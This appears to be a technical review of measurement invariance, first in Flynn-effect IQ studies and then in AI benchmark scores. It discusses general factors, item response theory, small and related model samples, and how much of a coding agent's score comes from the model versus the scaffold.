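When Wicherts and colleagues let the intercepts of Similarities and Comprehension differ between generations, all three abilities still showed gains. The 19.8 points therefore include both a rise in abilities that several subtests share and an additional rise on those two subtests. This conclusion depends on the other nine subtests measuring the abilities the same way in both generations.

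None of the other four data sets satisfied full invariance either. Denmark assesses nearly all young men for military service, so a change in who agreed to take the test is less likely to explain the Danish result. But samples of draftees are so large that a failed chi-square test may reflect only trivial differences in intercepts.

In four of the five data sets, a model with partial invariance did fit, and most of these four showed some gain in the latent abilities. The study found that gains in the common factors did not fully explain the gains in scores, and that some subtests, but not all, had shifted independently of those factors. It did not show that the Flynn effect had nothing to do with intelligence, though people sometimes cite it for that claim.

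A gain in a common factor is also not quite the same as a gain in g. If only g had risen, it would have raised all three abilities in the WAIS, and these would have raised each subtest score in proportion to its loading. The intercepts would then have been equal. They weren't, so a rise in g can't be the only cause. But the three abilities could have risen for separate reasons, so their gains don't prove that g rose.

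### Questions that get harder or easier with age

Researchers who have the answers to individual questions can look for the cause more closely. A question can become harder or easier even if nobody edits it. A question about a politician who was famous in 1970 will be harder for people born in 1990, and one that uses a rare word will become easier if the word becomes common.

Beaujean and Osterlind used item response theory, a family of models that includes the Rasch model, to compare American children in different years. Most of the apparent gain in vocabulary disappeared when they accounted for changes in the questions, but part of the gain in mathematics remained.

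The same problem can produce a false decline. In 2015, Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that intelligence was falling in France, because a recent sample had scored lower on the 1999 version of the WAIS than people did when it was new. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, looked at the subtests separately and found that scores had declined only on the five based on cultural knowledge and stayed constant on the rest. The more a subtest depended on culture, the more its scores had declined, with a correlation of 0.95. When they tested the questions in those five subtests for DIF, about a quarter were significantly harder for the recent sample at equal ability. The lower scores seem to come from knowing less of what people knew in 1999 rather than from reasoning less well.

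Gonthier and Grégoire then studied questions that appeared in more than one of the French editions of the WAIS from 1989, 1999 and 2009. In *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time*, they found that over half of these questions had changed, mostly by becoming harder for people of equal ability. The changes were each small, but together hid about 3 points of gain per decade, as much as the usual Flynn effect. After correcting for this, they found that ability had risen in the first decade and stagnated in the second.

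A lack of invariance doesn't necessarily mean the gains were exaggerated. The intercepts of Similarities and Comprehension shifted upwards in the Netherlands, while the French questions mostly shifted the other way.

### Practice, coaching and learned ways of reasoning

People score higher when they retake an IQ test a few weeks later, but nobody thinks they have become more intelligent in between. These gains are therefore a natural comparison for the Flynn effect. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies of repeated testing, with 26,990 people in total. After correction for statistical artefacts, the correlation between subtests' g loadings and their score gains was −1.00, meaning that the more a subtest measured g, the less people improved on it.

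This correlation is much stronger than the −0.38 for gains between generations, so the two kinds of gain probably have different causes. But as before, the correlation could have been −1.00 even if everyone's ability had also risen by 10 points, as long as practice added enough to the tests with low loadings. The stronger reason to think practice doesn't raise g is that a few hours with a test seem unlikely to change someone's general intelligence.

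Greater familiarity with tests probably explains some of the Flynn effect. People in 1990 had taken more multiple-choice exams than people in 1930 and may have been more willing to guess. But Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which substantial gains remained after researchers controlled for changes in test-taking behaviour.

A more interesting possibility is that people learned a way of reasoning that the tests reward. This could explain why the gains are so large on Raven's matrices, which psychologists had considered almost free of cultural influence. Corresponding figures in the grid look alike in the easy puzzles, but in the harder ones they may look completely different, and the test taker has to match them by their role, for example as the figure that appears only once in its row.

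*A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) proposes that people born more recently have learned to look for such roles. Fox and Mitchum used the theory to predict which puzzles should show the largest differences between generations, and checked the predictions against old test data. As predicted, people born around 1940 did worse than people born around 1990 on the puzzles that required more abstract matching. Invariance also failed, because among people with the same total score, those in the earlier generation had worked out more of the rules. The raw scores therefore underestimated them.

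This is better evidence about the cause than a failed invariance test alone, because many things could shift a subtest's intercept but few would predict which puzzles should change the most. It also fits the earlier experiments in which a short video about the rules of such puzzles improved people's scores, since fifty years of schooling and technology could plausibly have at least as large an effect.

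It is less clear whether the new habit of reasoning counts as a rise in intelligence. If people use it only on matrices, it presumably does not. If it also helps them learn algebra or follow a legal argument, they have become better at solving new problems, which is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence.

### The debate since 2024

The gains have slowed or reversed in some countries. *The negative Flynn Effect* (Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn, 2016) found nine studies reporting declines in seven countries. As the French case shows, a decline may come from the test questions, and researchers now often test for invariance before interpreting a change.

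Their results don't agree. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 German secondary school students who took the same 16 figural reasoning questions in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Scores fell by about 5 IQ points over the decade, and strict invariance held by the usual standard, since CFI fell by only 0.004. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found gains in Austria between 2005 and 2018 on all six parts of an intelligence test, and the parts passed their invariance tests. *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories* (Fuchs, 2025) found that scores on Raven's matrices rose by about 4 points a decade between 2001 and 2024 in samples from German-speaking countries, and invariance held there too.

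The change in test format may explain part of the German decline. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022. Latent ability fell by about 3.8 points between 2012 and 2018, compared with 1.4 points between 2018 and 2022. Oberleiter and colleagues conclude from strict invariance that the format was not responsible. But strict invariance would also hold if the screen made all 16 questions harder in proportion to their loadings.

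These recent studies also tested something narrower than Wicherts and colleagues did, namely whether the questions within one subtest work the same way in different years. If they do, a higher score on the number series can mean that people have become better at number series. Finding out whether g rose requires comparing the gains on different subtests with the subtests' loadings on g. In the Austrian data, the gains ranged from about 3 to 14 IQ points depending on the subtest, and invariance within each subtest doesn't show that a single rise in g produced that range.

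Andrzejewski and colleagues were more interested in whether g had become weaker, meaning that different abilities had become less closely related. A single factor explained 90.8% of the variance in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Juan-Espinosa and colleagues had found a clearer fall in American children. At age 7, g accounted for about 46% of the variance in the 1949 first edition of the Wechsler test for children and 43% in the 1991 third edition. A popular explanation is that modern societies reward specialisation, so people develop some abilities more than others.

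Weaker correlations between tests don't imply a lower average level of g. If everyone's g rose by 10 points, the correlations would stay the same, because they depend only on differences between people. If people became more specialised, the correlations could fall while the average level of g rose.

Results from the newest American adult test suggest that IQ gains in the United States have slowed. According to Fuchs, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts them at 1.2 points a decade, less than half the historical rate. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes from 1909 to 2025, found that changes in narrow abilities ranged from −0.11 to +0.30 IQ points a year. It also found that failures of invariance substantially influenced the results, which limits what we can conclude from many of the older comparisons.

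### A new test on children in Louisville

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether the gains were in g. It used data on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took the Wechsler test for children repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and covered three editions of the test, so the researchers could study the effects of birth year and edition in the same sample and separate both from the effects of growing older.

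They used a version of the MIMIC model in which year of birth can raise a subtest score either through g or directly. When they allowed no direct effects, g rose by 3.1 IQ points per decade of birth. They then allowed direct effects on one subtest at a time. These should have been about zero if the gains had come only from g, but 8 of the 11 subtests showed direct effects of birth year or of the test's edition. Coding, in which children copy symbols at speed, gained 3.25 points a decade more than its g loading predicted, while Vocabulary gained 3.25 points less. In general, subtests that involve reasoning with pictures and patterns gained more than g predicted, and verbal subtests gained less.

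The results differ from the Dutch ones. Similarities gained too much in the Netherlands but about 1 point a decade too little in Louisville, where Comprehension gained roughly the right amount. The two studies tested people of different ages in different countries, and one modelled three abilities while the other modelled only g. But a fixed flaw in these subtests that made scores drift upwards would probably have appeared in both studies.

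The figure of 3.1 points is uncertain. The model fitted poorly, with a CFI of about 0.62, where researchers usually want more than 0.95. Giangrande and colleagues think this is partly because one factor is too simple for the Wechsler test, which also measures narrower verbal and non-verbal abilities. The analysis also tested one subtest at a time, using the other ten as anchors. If scores on the picture subtests rose for reasons unrelated to g, they would have raised the estimated gain in g and made Vocabulary seem to lag. It is equally possible that g rose by more than 3.1 points and that something else limited the gains on the verbal subtests.

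### Are gains outside g "hollow"?

Some researchers call gains that don't follow the g loadings "hollow", because people have improved at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. According to Fuchs, Flynn held a similar view in 1987, arguing that IQ tests did not measure real intelligence, so the gains could not show that it had risen. By 1999 he had come to think that the gains were real improvements in skills that modern culture values. He later wrote that people had put on "scientific spectacles", meaning the habits of classifying things, using logic and taking hypothetical questions seriously.

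Giangrande and colleagues also reject the word "hollow", for two reasons. First, g is a statistical summary of how test scores correlate, and some theories of intelligence don't need it. In one, mutualism, test scores correlate because abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, with no single ability behind them. If that is right, it makes little sense to dismiss a gain for not being in g. Second, they point out that nobody calls the losses from iodine deficiency, brain injury or alcohol exposure before birth hollow, even though the patterns of those losses don't match the g loadings either.

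The second argument is a good reason to think that a change can matter without being in g, but it doesn't show that the Flynn gains do. We know that brain injuries are harmful because we can see their effects on people's lives, without looking at test scores. We have little evidence of this kind that the Flynn gains matter. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that researchers have pointed to the falling age of top chess players and the growing number of scientific papers and patents. But chess players can now train with computers, and there are far more scientists than in 1950, so both trends could have happened without any change in how well people think.

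## Do AI benchmark scores have a general factor, and can it be estimated?

To test IQ gains for measurement invariance, psychologists needed a latent ability, such as g, that they could estimate in each generation. Researchers comparing groups of AI models need one too. The obvious candidate is a general factor in benchmark scores. There is good evidence that one exists, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It is less clear what this factor represents. The available models are also so few and so closely related that researchers often can't estimate how each task depends on it.

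### How strong is the general factor?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews the early attempts to find a general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models. It found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks and described the scores with three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The three-factor model fitted poorly (CFI = 0.70), as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so small a sample.

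Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed redundant models from a set of 3,862 on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in these models' scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of only 77 models. The first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for about 80%.

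The 2026 figures vary more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a few well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and *Messier* (2026) used benchmarks for agents.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
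|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 55% |

These percentages are easier to interpret as correlations. If five tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component explains (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 20% even when the tests are unrelated. A share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, and a share of 55% to about 0.44. So a model's success at one kind of agent task is a fairly weak predictor of its success at another. Scaffolds may be part of the reason, because the *Messier* corpus contains more than one agent for some models, and differences between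 scaffolds would weaken the correlations between scores on different tasks.

The strength of the factor also depends on which models researchers include. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, tests correlate only if their items are of the right difficulty to separate the test takers. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 1 and a residual variance of 1. If ability has variance V, the correlation between the tests is V/(V + 1). In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best ones, ability might have a standard deviation of 2, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among the leading models alone, the standard deviation might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.2, even though the tests and their loadings are the same.

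### Does it stand for size or release date?

Unlike people, language models have a known size, the number of parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

Release dates could produce a general factor in a similar way. Two skills might be unrelated among the models of any one year, each with a standard deviation of 1, while developers raise the average of each by 2 points a year. If researchers pool the models from three successive years, the two skills will correlate at 0.73, the same as the average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests, even though the correlation within each year is still zero. Researchers who want to compare years therefore need to estimate the loadings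 within each year, as psychologists did within each generation.

Size doesn't seem to explain most of the factor, however. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles and other tasks that were difficult for early language models. Removing the part of each score that parameter count predicts lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%.

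Parameter count is a crude measure of what goes into a model, though. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks might collectively measure a combination of model size and the amount of training data. Controlling for parameter count alone wouldn't rule this out.

The factor could still be an ability even if it correlated perfectly with size or training. Older children do better on nearly every mental test, but psychologists compare children of the same age rather than conclude that the tests measure age. Similarly, larger models may do better because they are more capable. An invariance test would face a more serious problem if size raised scores on some benchmarks by more than a gain in ability predicts.

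### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's solution is to put size into the factor model. The structured capabilities model has two parts:

capability = w × log(parameter count) + remainder

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The first part comes from scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models get larger. The second part is the usual factor model, in which each test has an error term that accounts for variation specific to that test. Kearns used five capabilities, so each score depends on the sum of five such products.

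Percentage scores can't keep rising linearly as models grow, so Kearns corrects each one for guessing and takes the log-odds. On a subtask with five answer options, guessing gives 20%. A score of 60% becomes ln[(0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.6)] = 0, and 90% becomes ln[(0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9)], or about 1.9.

The first rival is an ordinary factor model of the kind Burnell and colleagues used. On Kearns's data, its dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, which uses log-odds and includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The change to log-odds broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. When Kearns fitted a version with log-odds but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. These results don't support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor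 was an illusion caused by leaving out size.

There may still be a general factor. The model allows the five factors to correlate, so a more general ability could lie above them, just as g could lie above the three abilities in the Dutch WAIS data. Adding size improved AIC and BIC, two indices that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, as expected if size helps to predict scores, which nobody disputes. But CFI and RMSEA got slightly worse.

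The second rival method is Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which treat principal components as the capabilities. Components have no error term, so the quirks of a test can end up in the estimate of capability. To compare the methods, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out subtask to fit how those scores depended on the capabilities, and used that fit to predict the highest 20%.

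The structured capabilities model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. This is weak evidence that it predicts better. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time if each model were equally likely to do better on any subtask. About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single subtask, and Kearns's own test showed no significant difference (p = 0.64).

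Both methods did much better than parameter count alone, which had an average squared error of 3.56. Scores on other subtasks evidently add a lot of useful information beyond size, which is another reason to doubt that the general factor is just size.

The structured capabilities model is also limited as a test of invariance, because size can affect a score only through a capability. To find out whether some benchmarks favour large models at equal ability, researchers would need to add a direct effect of size on benchmark scores, like the direct effect of group on a test in the MIMIC model described earlier.

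### Average accuracy or a latent trait

Most benchmarks define capability as average accuracy, while item response theory defines it as a latent ability, θ. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, by Jo and Wilson, argues that evaluators should state which definition they use, because the two can lead to different conclusions from the same results.

When all the models attempt the same tasks, the two rankings always agree under the Rasch model, but they can differ when tasks have different slopes. Suppose that a benchmark has five tasks with a slope of 2 and five with a slope of 0.5:

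| | Steep tasks solved | Shallow tasks solved | Accuracy | Sum of the slopes of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 60% | 6.0 |

The estimate of θ depends on the last column because success on a steep task is better evidence of ability. A therefore has the higher estimated ability, although B has the higher accuracy.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found a real example in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. On its government and politics questions, models with similar average scores could have noticeably different estimated abilities. When plotted, the models formed several curved bands, one of which consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral. Weighting each question by its slope nearly merged the bands, as the arithmetic above implies.

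The two definitions usually give similar rankings. Jo and Wilson tried both on seven models and eight tasks, and the order of the models was generally the same. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between ability and accuracy for 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions.

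Both definitions involve arbitrary choices. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law much more weight. The weights in a latent trait come from estimated slopes, which depend on the AI models used to estimate them. For a particular workload, average accuracy on that workload is probably the better guide, but invariance tests need the latent trait.

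A single trait may not be enough to explain performance on some tasks. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing in which a question requires several skills at once. To solve 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a child must be able to both add and subtract. Many agent tasks are probably like this. An agent that can't use a terminal will fail some programming tasks however well it understands the code, but a statistical model that adds up its abilities would let its understanding of code make up for the missing skill.

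### Do tests for people work on language models?

Even if AI scores have a general factor, the narrower abilities need not be the same as in people. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the leaderboard tasks into abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The model that did fit combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge into one ability, and its general factor affected every task.

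Sühr and colleagues took a personality questionnaire designed for people, gave it to GPT-4 100 times, and compared the answers with those of 470 people. One item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so this trait explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to it and 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

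This comparison is imperfect because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas the 100 runs used the same model and differed mainly through random sampling of its answers. We wouldn't expect one person's answers on 100 occasions to vary in the same way as the answers of 100 people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed in other experiments, such as those in which the model played different personas.

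Similar average scores for models and people would be weak evidence that the test works. Average answers to personality questionnaires tend to be near the middle of the scale, and some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that always picked the same option could score like an average person.

### Thousands of tasks and tens of models

AI data usually covers many more questions than models, whereas an IQ study might give a dozen subtests to a thousand people. For example, the shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has results from 69 models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and from 55 models on the 350 questions of JudgeBench.

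Adding tasks improves estimates of a model's ability but does little to improve estimates of each task's properties. Takayama and Shimizu showed this in simulations with known abilities and difficulties. The error in a model's estimated ability fell with the square root of the number of tasks, while the error in a task's estimated difficulty and slope fell with the square root of the number of models. Researchers can therefore measure a model well even when the estimates for individual tasks are uncertain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, reports predicting a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions. But invariance tests compare the tasks themselves across groups, so they need many models.

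With 30 models per group, a test can reliably detect only large differences in a task's difficulty between groups. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of solving the task and we already know the models' abilities. The standard error of the task's difficulty is then 1/√(30 × 0.25), or about 0.37 logits, in each group, and about 0.52 logits for the difference between two groups. The task would have to be roughly 1.4 logits easier in one group for a test at the usual 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time. A difference that large would raise a 50% chance of success to about 80%. Testing 500 unbiased tasks at the same level would also produce about 25 false positives on average.

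Factor analysis of individual tasks is even harder. The 428 questions that Sharma and colleagues analysed have over 91,000 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from 29 models, so confirmatory factor analysis was impossible. They instead used omega, an index that estimates how much of the variance in the total score comes from the general factor. Omega was 0.998, and they concluded that the benchmark measures a single ability.

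However, they calculated omega from a model that already assumed a single factor, and with 428 questions the result was almost certain to be close to 1. Omega would be about 0.98 even if the factor explained only 9% of the variance in each question. Their finding that ability on single subjects correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with overall ability is better evidence, though each subject's questions also count towards the overall estimate.

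The choice of software also affects the estimates. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools on simulated results based on six real benchmarks, under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed, both of which are common in AI data.

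### Related models

A large leaderboard may contain much less information than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took 1,000 open models from one leaderboard and found that 869 were distinct, and that these came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Many were presumably small modifications of the same original.

For n models in equal groups of m, the formula survey statisticians use for effective sample size is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. For 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20, a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample of about 95. If the models in each group were identical, the effective sample would be 50.

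Splitting the models at random may not reveal this kind of dependence. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* split the models randomly into two halves and estimated the difficulty of every question in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, which shows that they are stable for this mix of models. But both halves contained models from the same families, so the result doesn't show that the estimates would be stable in a new family.

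It is also unclear what population the models represent. Companies tend to release the models that did well in their own tests, and many more models are derived from popular open models than from others.

### What helps?

The easiest way to reduce noise in a model's results is to run it several times on each task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ran selected models up to 32 times per task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the standard error of its success rate is 50 percentage points with one attempt and about 9 with 32. But as Takayama and Shimizu emphasise, repeated attempts don't add independent test takers. They don't show whether the same tasks would be hard for a different model.

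For multiple-choice questions, researchers can sometimes use the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models without such probabilities, adding 50 models with them improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. The method isn't much use for agents, which may run commands for an hour before they submit anything.

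Choosing models with a wide range of abilities also makes slopes easier to estimate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* divided models into bands by overall capability and picked one from each, with a few extra from the top and bottom. However, the wider range makes the general factor look stronger.

Researchers can also treat the tasks as a random sample and estimate how much tasks vary in general before estimating each one. Suppose they compare two groups of 30 models on 500 tasks, and the estimated shifts in difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.72 logits. Noise alone would give about 0.52, so the true shifts must have a standard deviation of about 0.5 (0.52² + 0.5² ≈ 0.72²). This is good evidence that some tasks work differently in the two groups, even though researchers may not be able to tell which.

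Researchers can use the same figures to judge how far to trust each estimate. About half of the variance in the estimated shifts is noise, so if a task's estimated shift is 1.5 logits, the best guess for its true shift is about 0.7. This adjustment, called shrinkage, prevents many false alarms, but it also makes real and unusually large shifts look smaller than they are. *Reliable and Efficient* describes a related method that predicts a question's difficulty from its text, which could give each task a better starting estimate than the overall average.

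Finally, researchers can test invariance by simulation. They fit a statistical model in which the tasks work the same way in both groups, then use it to generate, say, 1,000 artificial data sets with the same numbers of AI models and tasks as the real data. If the statistical model fits the real data worse than it fits 95% of the artificial data sets, this counts against invariance. This method does not rely on chi-square cut-offs that assume large samples. Researchers can also add a known shift to some tasks in the simulated data to see how often the test detects it. However, the simulations must include the similarities between related AI models, or the test will look more reliable than it is.

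### Which invariance tests are still feasible?

With tens of models, researchers can still test for a shift in a group of tasks chosen in advance, such as all those that require internet access. Averaging over 50 tasks would reduce the standard error in the earlier example from 0.52 logits to about 0.07. The true error would be larger, since a model unusually good at one of these tasks is probably good at the others. But a shift of half a logit might well be detectable, though it usually wouldn't be on a single task.

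Researchers can also run the same models under two conditions. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards. The first recorded the probability each model assigned to the right answer, and the second recorded whether the model's answer was right. The models' estimated abilities tended to be higher on the second. Much of the gap disappeared when they scored the models on the first leaderboard by their most probable answer. This kind of comparison works with few models because each one serves as its own control.

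With only 30 models, researchers mostly can't test whether single tasks have equal slopes, because there are only a few models at each level of ability. They can combine the tasks into a few subtest scores and compare the loadings between groups, but even this probably requires hundreds of reasonably independent models in each group.

Only the large leaderboards of open models come close to that number, and their results are mostly for multiple-choice questions answered without tools. To extend this work to agents, researchers would need results for each task from many more agents. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should routinely publish these results, since an overall score can't show whether a benchmark's tasks measure the same thing.

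## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold?

Even with only a few models, researchers can run each one in several scaffolds to see how much of an agent's ability comes from its model and how much from its scaffold. On public leaderboards of coding agents, most of the differences in ability seem to come from the models. But the shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the comparison includes, and part of an agent's ability comes from the particular combination of model and scaffold.

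### Four agents

Suppose a developer has an old and a new model and an old and a new scaffold, and runs all four combinations on the same benchmark:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

In log-odds, the old model scores −0.85 in the old scaffold and −0.41 in the new one, and the new model scores 0 and 0.85. The new model therefore adds 0.85 logits in the old scaffold and 1.25 in the new one. The new scaffold adds 0.44 logits to the old model and 0.85 to the new one. Each upgrade helps more when the other is already in place, as might happen if the new scaffold has a tool that only the new model can use well.

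The rise from 30% to 70% is a gain of about 1.7 logits, and the model's share of it depends on which upgrade came first. A developer who upgraded the model first would credit it with half of the gain, and one who upgraded the scaffold first would credit the model with about three quarters. Averaging over the two orders gives the model 62%, but taking the average is only a convention.

Someone who saw only the 30% and the 70% would know even less. The new model might score 70% in the old scaffold too, or the old model might score 70% in the new one. Testing on more tasks wouldn't show which is true, because the model and the scaffold changed together.

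The model and scaffold interact when their separate gains don't sum to the combined gain. Here the interaction is 0.41 logits, the difference between the scaffold's gain with the old model and its gain with the new one. Without it, the new model in the new scaffold would have scored 61% (log-odds of 0.44).

### Can we simply add the two parts?

Ge and colleagues assume that there is no interaction:

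log-odds of success = model's ability + scaffold's ability − difficulty of the task

This lets them predict the results of an agent that nobody has run, as long as its model and its scaffold have each appeared in other agents. They tested the formula on held-back results from SWE-bench Verified. A randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time. But replacing the sum of the two abilities with the larger one gave 93.7%, and multiplying them gave 93.3%. This measure mostly rewards knowing which tasks are hard. In a related test, a method that ignored the agent and used only each task's average success rate reached about 85%.

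A better check uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. Its creators ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams ran the same models in their own scaffolds. Ge and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the Terminus 2 runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with the model part of the sum, estimated from all the runs.

The two sets of estimates overlap, because "all the runs" includes the Terminus 2 runs, and the average model had run in only about two other scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) removed this overlap by estimating each model's part without any Terminus 2 runs and comparing it with the Terminus 2 results for 25 models. The correlation was still 0.95. This is good evidence that a model's part holds beyond the scaffolds used to estimate it, at least when the models range from weak to very strong.

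The scaffold estimates are much less certain. Of the 72 scaffolds in the analysis by Ge and colleagues, 46 appeared only once, and those that appeared once with a strong model tended to receive high ability estimates. AgentScope ranked first and Claude Code ranked 65th. Claude Code's low estimate has some support, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in four other scaffolds than in Claude Code. A scaffold with a single run has no such comparison to support its rank.

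### Does the best scaffold stay the best?

If the abilities of the model and scaffold simply add, a scaffold that is better with one model is better with all of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. They found nine cases in which teams had submitted two models in the same two scaffolds, like the four agents above. In six, the interaction between model and scaffold was significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

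The scale may explain some of these interactions, because Liu and colleagues counted solved tasks instead of using log-odds. A scaffold that always adds 0.8 logits would raise a score of 34% by 19 points but a score of 75% by only 12. But in two cases the order of the scaffolds reversed, which a change of scale can't explain. With GPT-4o, a scaffold from the software company EPAM solved 26% of the tasks and Agentless solved about 39%, while with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's scaffold solved more than Agentless.

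I don't think this reversal is strong evidence of an interaction. EPAM led by only about 2 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score is an average of three submissions that solved 40%, 55% and 63% of the tasks. If EPAM had made only the first submission, Agentless would have led by about 11 points with Claude and 13 with GPT-4o, and there would be almost no interaction. With only the third, the interaction would have been about 25 points. The three submissions had the same scaffold name and model, but EPAM may have improved the scaffold between them. The significance tests accounted for the choice of tasks in the benchmark but not for variation between submissions.

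Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold can recover a ranking of models from these submissions. Whether that is true in practice depends on how large the interactions between models and scaffolds are compared with the differences between models. Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds and found that their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both times with small gaps.

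### A third part for the pair

To measure the interactions, Bulut adds a term to the sum:

ability of an agent = model part + scaffold part + pair part

The pair part is whatever the model and scaffold parts can't explain. In the example with four agents, it would be about +0.1 logits for the old model in the old scaffold and for the new model in the new one, and about −0.1 for the two mixed agents. Statisticians call this a cross-classified model because each run belongs to two overlapping groups, much as a pupil belongs to both a school and a neighbourhood. The method treats the parts of each kind as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. Each kind's share is its variance divided by the sum of all three variances. If the pair variance is zero, the formula reduces to the one Ge and colleagues use, so comparing the fit with and without the pair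 part tests whether the model and scaffold parts simply add.

These are the results for the two benchmarks. The "crossed" rows include only models tested in at least two of the remaining scaffolds, and scaffolds tested with at least two of the remaining models. The ranges in brackets are bootstrap intervals, obtained by refitting the method to simulated data.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
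|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

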